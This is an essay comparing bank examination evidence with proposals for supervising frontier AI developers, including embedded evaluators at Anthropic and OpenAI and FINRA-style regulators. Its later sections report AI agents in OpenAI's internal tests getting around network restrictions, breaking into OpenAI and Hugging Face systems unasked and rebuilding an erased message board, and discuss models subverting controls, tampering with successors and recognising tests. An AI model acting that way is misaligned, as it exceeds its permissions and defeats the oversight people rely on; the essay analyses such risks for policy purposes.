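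While Portugal was receiving an international bailout, supervisors and outside auditors inspected its eight largest banking groups, covering loans to construction, property and related businesses in 2012 and company loans in general in 2013. In *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from both inspected and uninspected banks, and compared how each bank treated them before and after the inspections. They focused on failing firms, mainly those that owed more than their assets were worth. After an inspection, the chance that an inspected bank would refinance such a firm fell by about 4 percentage points, or a fifth.

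The 2012 inspection changed lending only in the sectors it covered. The same banks kept refinancing failing firms in other sectors. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that banks responded to the losses inspectors made them record rather than to a general fear of being caught. This suggests that a few spot checks may not improve a company's conduct everywhere.

The two inspections took 347 people a total of 153,000 hours and cost perhaps €10 million. They covered €92 billion of loans, and the banks had to set aside almost €2 billion more for losses. By contrast, Bonfim and colleagues cite research in which stricter capital requirements in Portugal did not curb lending to failing firms, because the requirements gave banks more reason to hide losses.

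Supervisors chose the Portuguese banks for their size, so the study compares large banks with small ones during a crisis. Comparing loans to the same firm removes differences between borrowers, but large banks might have started treating failing firms differently for reasons other than examination, such as pressure to raise capital.

Supervisors may not always need to visit banks. Brazil's central bank uses software to help supervise them. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) reports that when the central bank acted on the software's results, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weak firms. This gives some support to Tarullo's proposal for warning software.

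### Different examiners at the same bank

Examiners can spend the same amount of time at a bank and still reach different conclusions. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules, so if a bank's rating regularly changes with the examiner, the examiner is probably the reason.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare federal and state examiners. Their sample covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often.

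The disagreement alone does not show which examiners were right. But banks whose state examiners were more lenient were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that some of the leniency was a mistake. Differences between state economies might explain part of this correlation.

In the 2012 version of their study, Agarwal and colleagues said that regulatory capture and differences in staff could explain some of the state examiners' leniency. In the 2013 version, they emphasised resources and concern for the local economy instead, and found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Kandrac and Schlusche report that the study also found no relationship between the number of examiners and leniency, so an agency could hire more examiners without becoming stricter.

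### Whether supervisors see failures coming

Correia and colleagues used confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations to see whether supervisors recognise failing banks. Their data cover around 10,000 American banks from 2000 to 2023, about 550 of which failed. Of the ratings given in the year before a bank failed, 70 percent were 5, the worst score, and only 7 percent were 1 or 2. About 30 percent of banks rated 5 failed within three years, compared with almost none of those rated 1 or 2.

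Supervisors were much worse at predicting failures further ahead. In slides from February 2026, Correia and colleagues compare the ratings with simple measures from banks' financial statements, such as capital, income, funding and loan growth. The table gives the chance that each method would rank a bank that later failed as riskier than one that did not. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

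| | Failure within one year | Failure four to five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' ratings | 96% | 66% |
| Financial statements | 94% | 78% |

Rapid loan growth was an especially useful early warning, but supervisors' ratings did not fully reflect it.

The score at one year is high partly because supervisors decide when to close most failing banks, so they are predicting their own decisions. Of 557 commercial bank failures since 2000, 529 happened on a Friday, when the FDIC prefers to close banks.

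In the five years before failure, a typical bank's capital fell by about 9 percent of its assets. About 4 percentage points of that decline appeared only when the bank corrected financial statements it had already filed, and banks were much more likely to make corrections just after an examination. Over 80 percent of failing banks faced public enforcement action, compared with 35 percent of survivors. But only about a quarter of failing banks went through prompt corrective action, the steps that Congress made mandatory in 1991. The rest often avoided it because their recorded capital did not fall far enough until shortly before they failed.

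### Strict examination after the losses

Correia and colleagues used the same rotation as Agarwal and colleagues to measure the effect of strictness. They studied about 3,600 state-chartered banks around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Some happened to be due for a federal examination in the following 18 months, and others for a state one.

Banks that got the stricter federal examiners were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail by the end of 2013, a large effect given that only 3.4 percent of banks in the sample failed. Those that failed did so about 14 months sooner, and their failures cost the insurance fund about 9 percentage points less as a share of the bank's assets, compared with an average cost of 22 percent. Stricter examination also reduced lending by about 6 percent by 2013, but the difference had disappeared by 2018.

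Kandrac and Schlusche found that less supervision led to more failures, while Correia and colleagues found that stricter supervision also led to more failures. Both findings can be true because the changes in supervision came at different stages. In 1984, savings and loans were still deciding which risks to take, and a supervisor could discourage them. By late 2008, banks had already made the bad loans, so a strict examiner could mostly just make them recognize their losses and close the worst banks sooner. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of examiners, since a good one may prevent some failures and bring others forward.

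The estimate of savings to the insurer is weaker than the others. It rests on 116 failed banks and only narrowly passes a lenient statistical test. A lower cost per failure also may not mean a lower total cost. Suppose 100 identical banks each have assets of 100. If 2 fail under lenient examiners and each failure costs the insurer 28 percent of the bank's assets, the insurer pays 56. If 5 fail under strict examiners at 19 percent each, it pays 95. Strictness might still save money if the lenient examiners had left other insolvent banks open to fail later.

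Most of the banks were small and got into trouble through bad loans, so the results may not apply to large banks or to banks like SVB, which lost money when interest rates rose. Correia and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether American supervision is too strict or too lenient overall.

### Deposit insurance across countries

The effects of deposit insurance, the other half of the bargain, are harder to study because a country usually insures all its banks at once. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. This fits what Calomiris and Jaremski found in the American states. The effect was stronger where insurance covered more deposits, where the scheme had a fund, and where the government ran it. These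 features make the promise to depositors more believable, which may give them less reason to watch their banks.

The harm from deposit insurance was greater in countries that had deregulated interest rates and in those with weak institutions. This fits the idea that good supervision can offset moral hazard, but countries with capable bank examiners also tend to have better courts and less corruption, and any of these might explain the difference. Governments may also introduce insurance because they already expect trouble at their banks, which would make insurance look more dangerous than it is.

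### Attention, strictness and timing

Examination seems to change how banks behave, since banks in several countries took less risk or admitted more losses when supervisors looked more closely. The best evidence concerns loans and accounts, the financial matters on which Bowman wants examiners to concentrate. None of the studies separates the effect of criticising a bank's loans from that of criticising its management, although the changes on Italian boards suggest that the two are connected.

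The evidence on timing fits Barr's view better. Examiners' ratings were much less reliable when a bank could still have changed course easily than in its final year, when little could be done except limit the damage. More examination hours or stricter examiners may not solve this if ratings mainly describe a bank's present condition.

### Rare disasters and companies without loan books

These methods work because there are thousands of banks and hundreds of them have failed. With a handful of frontier AI developers and no catastrophe so far, the same methods would reveal very little. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. If inspection halved the annual risk to 1 percent, the chance would rise to about 61 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe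 would therefore be weak evidence that inspection had worked, and a catastrophe could happen while regulators waited for stronger evidence.

Even in banking, these studies provide little evidence about the rarest and worst events. The research on strict and lenient examiners excludes banks with more than $10 billion in assets, whose failure could do the most damage to the wider economy.

Bank researchers can also study smaller problems that come before a failure. American banks report their loans, losses and capital every quarter on standard forms. When an examiner calls a loan bad, later payments help show whether the examiner was right. AI developers have no comparable accounts. An evaluator might find that a model sometimes deceives its users in tests, but nobody knows how much this adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and another developer may have run different tests, which would make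 the results hard to compare.

In a revised summary of their paper, Correia and colleagues stress that supervisors help to produce the hard information they later act on, by making troubled banks recognise losses. Inspectors of AI developers would have to do much more to produce such information, starting with agreement on what to count.

AI inspectors could at least make their work easier to evaluate by choosing the order of inspections at random, much as the Italian algorithm seems to do. Researchers could then compare developers that had been inspected with those still waiting, to see whether developers disclosed or fixed more problems after a visit. If a government began inspecting every developer on the same day and with the same intensity, there would be no comparison group.

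## Anthropic's embedded evaluators and the banking precedent

Nobody has yet inspected AI developers in random order, but in the autumn of 2026 two of them began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, which no law required. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had proposed this arrangement in his essay of 12 September.

AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and Amodei feared this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. An incident at OpenAI also alarmed him. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions. They broke into parts of the computer systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

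Amodei wanted developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Competitors can't rely on a promise to slow down unless somebody checks it, so he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess, during and after training, whether models were aligned, meaning that they pursued the goals their developers intended. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent. Amodei also asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

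His comparison with banking was about where supervisors work. He noted that banks sometimes have supervisors "embedded along with employees". This describes resident examiners, although those from the New York Fed had begun moving out of the banks by 2014.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised "employee level" access on the same day. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

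### The evaluators arrive

The first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Faculty's staff would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The money is for building the capacity to do such evaluations, so it covers more than examining Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

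In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR team is smaller than any New York Fed team that monitored a large bank in 2014, the smallest of which had eight people, though Anthropic employs far fewer people than those banks did.

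Anthropic relies on evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

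Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than a promise of employee-like access, because an external auditor could test a finished model without entering the developer's offices. It fits the White House's preference for the industry to police itself, which Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. A White House official told Curi that companies worried about their models had "every right, reason and ability to throttle" them.

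### METR's first results

METR had criticised Anthropic's safety claims before METR staff were embedded at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. After reading some non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

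On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published two documents based on what it called a high-access assessment. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

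The other document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, one of the two developments that had led Amodei to write his essay. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

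Earlier news reports seemed to conflict on these terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes reported that Anthropic could require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. In practice, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether the missing information mattered to its findings.

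Anyone can read a bank's quarterly accounts, but the examiner's opinion of the bank is secret. With Anthropic, METR's opinion is public, but most of the best evidence behind it is not. An investor who distrusts bank examiners can still analyse the accounts, which Correia and colleagues found to be the better early warning, while a reader who distrusts METR has much less evidence to analyse. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Other scientists might have helped if they could have seen it.

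The disagreement over the early warning threshold also shows the limits of METR's role. A bank examiner who thought a bank had misread an important limit could issue a supervisory finding, but METR could only publish its view, which it did almost four months after the date of the models in question.

### OpenAI's shorter visits

OpenAI took longer to start and offered less. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They receive "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

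METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Within that run, it can set its own priorities and study checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. Goodfire will analyse how models work internally, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is sending staff to OpenAI's offices for six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo said that six of its staff would spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

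These arrangements resemble examiners' visits to small banks more than the work of a resident examiner. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI claimed that the programme fulfilled the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz found that claim plausible and hoped that the pilots would lead to fuller access.

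The rules on conversations with employees are especially restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an employee might tell Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. Apollo could report the gap if it found it in the system's logs. If it had only the employee's word and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't reveal what the employee had said.

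The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, and careful evaluators would want to check them anyway. But bank examiners can act on what they hear without publishing it, which Apollo cannot do. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

### Bank examiners and embedded evaluators compared

| | Bank examination | Embedded evaluation |
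|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The law, according to the type of bank | The developer |
| Who pays | Mostly banks, through compulsory fees and premiums | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR says it takes no money from frontier developers |
| Legal right of access | Yes, including to question officers under oath | None, since access depends on the developer's agreement |
| Right to publish | Reports and ratings are secret, but formal orders are usually public | Evaluators may publish conclusions, but much of the evidence can stay secret |
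| Power to order changes or stop the business | Yes, up to closing the bank | None |
| Penalty for refusal | Fines, loss of deposit insurance, or prison for corrupt obstruction | Mainly bad publicity |
| What the examined company receives | Insured deposits and access to central bank loans | A better reputation |

An embedded evaluator therefore has something like a resident examiner's view of the company but almost none of the examiner's authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise argue that outsiders checking most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

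In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concluded that it was not, because METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges was writing a month before METR's team moved in, but the point about authority still applies. Anthropic is free to end the arrangement, although doing so would embarrass the company because METR could tell the public that it had lost access.

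The right to publish matters more to an embedded evaluator than it would to a bank examiner, who can still ask the agency to restrict a bank when warnings stay secret. Publicity is the main pressure METR can apply, so removing evidence from its reports weakens that pressure. METR's right to describe what is missing partly offsets the loss.

Publishing evaluators' findings is less dangerous in AI than in banking, where it could start a run. A bad report might drive away an AI developer's customers or lower its share price, but most of those customers have no deposits to withdraw. The stronger argument for secrecy in AI is that some evidence could help attackers or competitors.

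Reputation is a fragile reward for being inspected. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. But a developer's reputation gains most from inspection when its evaluators are satisfied. A seriously unfavourable report would make the evaluators less valuable to the company just when the public most needed them to stay. A bank with a poor rating, by contrast, still has insured deposits and would be in worse trouble without them.

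The New York Clearing House, which inspected its member banks by agreement, may be a closer precedent than government supervision. But the Clearing House could expel a member or refuse it emergency loans. METR and Accenture have nothing comparable to withhold from Anthropic.

### Payment and personal ties

Accenture has an obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. After a damaging report, Accenture could lose its evaluation work and be embarrassed in front of clients to whom it had recommended AI systems. But its experience with business customers may help it notice problems that a research group would miss, which is one reason Anthropic gave for choosing it.

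Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm whose own programmers rely heavily on Claude Code could fail this test under a strict reading of "operationally". Anthropic says it would prefer that a pooled fund or the government pay evaluators, but neither kind of funding exists yet.

Banks also pay much of the cost of their own supervision, but they can't stop paying when they dislike a report or switch to a more agreeable examiner while keeping the same charter. If developers had to pay into a common fund and had no say over whom it hired, their payments would give them much less influence over the result.

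METR has no such financial tie, but critics worry about personal ones. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

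AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to judging what models can do. Bank supervisors face the same choice between expertise and independence. Like them, OpenAI uses cooling-off periods, and its protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures. Cooling-off periods are harder to apply in a field with few experts, because barring everyone who recently worked for a frontier developer might leave hardly anyone able to do the job.

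METR's published work is some evidence of its independence. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in February and questioned the company's reading of the early warning threshold in November. An organisation afraid of losing Anthropic's favour might have been gentler. Still, outsiders can't tell whether METR softened anything else, because they can't see most of the evidence.

### What evaluators can see during development

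The strongest argument for embedding evaluators does not depend on the comparison with banks. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. Some of the most serious risks may arise during internal deployment, when, for example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's controls as well as the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret.

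Apollo is an evaluator and was already preparing to become an embedded one, so it stood to gain if developers accepted its argument. It began its pilot at OpenAI seven weeks after publishing the argument. But the Hugging Face incident supports Apollo's case. The agents misbehaved during internal training and testing, and a test of the finished model could not have caught the misbehavior in time.

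It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have caught them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Those engineers had at least as much access as any evaluator would have. Examiners at Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank also saw early signs of trouble and misjudged them. Evaluators might do better if they have time to follow up oddities that busy engineers ignore, which is a reason to give them few other duties as well as access to the company.

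The incident also suggests that a short visit could mislead inspectors. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and erased their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. An inspector who left right after checking the repairs might have reported that the problem was over.

Evaluators also need to agree on what they are checking. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science cannot yet support. Companies do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider can test cleanly, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that test. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise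 and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims a developer makes about safety, an approach borrowed from independent auditors in other industries. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. A single clear case in the records would disprove this claim, but finding none would be much less conclusive, because a model might have hidden its attempts or acted where nobody was monitoring it. Apollo will therefore also examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

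Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for frontier AI legislation. A legal requirement could stop a developer from ending the evaluators' access whenever it chose. Legislators would still have to decide who chooses the evaluators and what happens when a developer ignores them.

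## Proposals for a public supervisor of AI developers

Several people have proposed an overseer with more authority than METR has at Anthropic, and most of these proposals borrow from financial regulation. They differ on what should make a developer submit to the overseer.

### A ban on unsupervised development

Wills would start with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts government supervision. Developers that accepted would send regular reports on their work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could observe internal meetings and ask for more information about anything that worried them. They would learn how developers were using their own models, and would learn about new capabilities before the public did.

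At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. Wills's longer article, which Bennett quotes, adds the power to "undo" a deployment. That could work for a model running on the developer's own computers, but nobody can recall a model that other people have already downloaded.

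Wills prefers supervision to detailed rules because AI changes quickly and many of its worst risks are still speculative. A rule written today may soon be out of date or restrict something that turns out to be harmless. Supervisors can build expertise, watch for warning signs and hold off on strict rules until they see a reason for them. Wills notes that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where companies also know more than officials do.

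Developers would get very little in return. Wills expects companies that are open with their supervisors to receive lighter oversight, but this benefits only companies already under supervision. Apart from that, supervision is a condition of operating. Some state banks in 1934 could refuse federal examination and go without insurance, but a developer that refused supervision under Wills's law would have to give up frontier training or move it to another country. The closest banking precedent is the national bank charter of 1863, and even those chartered banks could issue notes guaranteed by the Treasury.

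A ban has the advantage of applying to every developer in the country, including those that see no benefit in inspection. But it gives developers a reason to stay just outside the law's scope. Banks once wrote 364-day credit lines to avoid a capital rule that applied to lines of a year and a day or longer, and a developer could train a model just below the computing threshold. Wills suggests that other technical measures could also define which developers are covered.

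Deciding what supervisors should aim for is harder. Tarullo would have bank supervisors base their goals on the capital rules. AI has few comparable rules, so the supervisors Wills proposes would have to decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear. That would give them unusually wide discretion, and Wills's own test requires weighing the dangers of official discretion against the goal of supervision.

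The current US administration is unlikely to adopt this plan. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said in July that the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

### A separate team for each developer

Bennett's essay builds on Wills's proposal and deals mostly with how supervisors would spend their time. Each developer would have its own team of supervisors, which would receive frequent reports, hold regular meetings and perhaps take automatic data feeds from the developer's internal monitoring systems. The team would occasionally investigate one subject in depth.

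Bennett would give supervisors access to any evidence that the company's own safety team relies on, or ought to. This would include records of a model's written reasoning, logs of its output, and versions that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Supervisors might sometimes need the training data, for example to check whether somebody had tampered with it. Bennett doubts that they would need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. That exception may be hard to keep, because a supervisor who wanted to know how much AI was speeding up a company's research, as METR did in October, might well need to know how quickly its algorithms were improving.

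This kind of supervision is expensive, and Bennett finds full versions of it only in finance and nuclear power, where accidents do great damage and there are few firms to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, and eight bank holding companies receive the Federal Reserve's most intensive supervision. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier. With 20 supervisors for each of six companies, the government would need only 120 people. If frontier models become much cheaper to build, there could be too many developers for this approach, and Bennett suggests lighter supervision for some of them.

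Supervisors might not need permanent desks at an AI developer. Nuclear inspectors have offices at power plants because they need to see physical equipment. Bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely, and British ones generally don't station staff permanently at banks. Bennett expects AI supervision to be more like bank supervision, except when supervisors examine the inner workings of a model. Access to a developer's internal systems while a model is still in training matters more than a permanent desk.

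Bennett's proposal for where supervisors should start is more doubtful. They would first judge how well the company manages its risks, then look deeper if something seems wrong, perhaps by trying to repeat a surprising safety test. The examiners at Wells Fargo also started with the bank's procedures, and for years they barely looked beyond them. Bennett acknowledges that AI lacks the accepted measures of risk that banking and nuclear power have, and sees this as a reason for flexible supervision. But without such measures, supervisors may settle for checking the paperwork.

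Supervisors would also depend on the company to select and summarise information, since nobody could read everything. Employees who wanted to hide something could discuss it in person. Bennett replies that other regulators would have even less information, which is true but doesn't establish how much a supervisor would miss.

### An outsider with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues think oversight will eventually need a law, but they don't want to wait for one. For now, they ask only that developers publish certain facts, including who in the company can stop a project. In the next stage, developers would sign a contract with an independent body. The contract would put a team of supervisors inside each company, with the same access as an employee. The supervisors would be paid from a pool funded by all the participating developers.

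A supervisor with a concern would take it first to a named senior person, then to the company's board, and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person outside the chief executive's control could stop three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment).

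The third power is meant for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. To use it, the supervisor would first have had to recognise the problem, which took OpenAI's own engineers about two months.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record how long each new generation of AI takes to build and to check. Developers would promise in advance to complete certain checks before taking the next step. A company that began training a new model while serious questions about the last one were unresolved would build up what they call "review debt". This could prompt supervisors to act before any harm occurs, which low capital often fails to do in banking. But a company could finish its reviews on time by asking easy questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and say the times show whether checking is keeping up, not whether a model is safe.

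The independent body would have five to seven members, none of them from a company it was judging. No contributor could provide more than 20 percent of its budget, so it would need at least five contributors. Both developers and investment funds would contribute, which makes that number easier to reach. The body's role is less clear, because the proposal describes it as neither a regulator nor an evaluator of models, yet gives it alone the power to extend an emergency stop. To decide whether a training run was too dangerous to resume, its members would need their own technical staff or would have to trust one side's account.

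The contract would be weakest when a developer had the most to lose from a stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer facing a stop on years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work somewhere else. They would begin the stops on training and release only after a set number of companies had joined, because the first to sign would otherwise be at a disadvantage. To keep developers in, they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to refuse to deal with unsupervised companies. This would resemble the New York Clearing House's power to expel a bank.

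Customers may have some reason to cooperate, since a hospital could use AI with more confidence if it could show who had checked the system. Investors have so much at stake that they are unlikely to punish a developer for avoiding a costly pause. The same paper says they are betting on speed and cites an estimate that Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in 11 months. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if developers adopted their ideas.

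### The plan for an AI version of FINRA

The proposal that came closest to US government policy was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Self-regulatory bodies like FINRA can investigate and fine their members and exclude them from the market. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that, in practice, most brokers can't do business without belonging to FINRA.

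On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test AI models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the plan.

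Within days, the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. In June the government had used export controls against Anthropic, which temporarily disabled two of its models, and OpenAI had significantly changed another model at the government's request. Both companies called these steps excessive. A standing regulator would at least be more predictable, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk both praised Hassabis's version.

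It is uncertain whom the new regulator would report to. In July, the plan was for it to report to the SEC, although it was unclear how the SEC would handle companies that had not yet gone public. In September, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) said that it would report to a Treasury official. The administration also circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

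An executive order might not have been enough. Most leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates their work on risk. An article in Lawfare argues that the group lacks FINRA's statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Only Congress can grant statutory authority. The law professor Kevin Frazier has examined whether giving such powers to a private body would be constitutional, in a paper summarised by Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

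Hassabis's 30-day review also comes late. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that most of the agents in the OpenAI incident were copies of an unreleased internal research model. A regulator that saw models only in the month before release would have had no reason to look at it.

### Conditions for a credible industry body

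Nguyen and colleagues think a body like FINRA could work, but they set several conditions. They worry most about who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the resulting ratings damaged public trust. FINRA tries to prevent this by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but those representatives may have their own conflicts of interest.

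One proposal separates the work of oversight into three parts. The people who decide what counts as safe would receive no money from AI companies. The companies could pay for shared testing tools. Established public-interest organisations would carry out the tests, perhaps with the RAND Corporation handling security questions and the Center for Democracy & Technology covering civil rights.

They would also require each company to commit money and access together for several years, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either one. The access would include unreleased internal models, which would correct the main weakness in Hassabis's plan. Because AI systems keep changing, they would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result, but this brings back the risk that a company with good procedures will pass while something goes wrong.

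These conditions would make the body more independent but harder to set up. It would need public or charitable money for its standards, and the administration had not settled how to fund even the simpler version.

### Whether industry should regulate itself

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory body could have a narrow role but objects to making it the whole system. One danger is that the rules would protect a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Banking gives this worry some support, since bankers came to value tight regulation partly because it limited competition. AI safety rules could unintentionally do the same, because a large developer can afford a compliance department more easily than a small one.

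*Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026), also written for the Roosevelt Institute, calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. This would bring in people with no financial stake in faster development, but it wouldn't by itself provide the expertise to test a frontier model.

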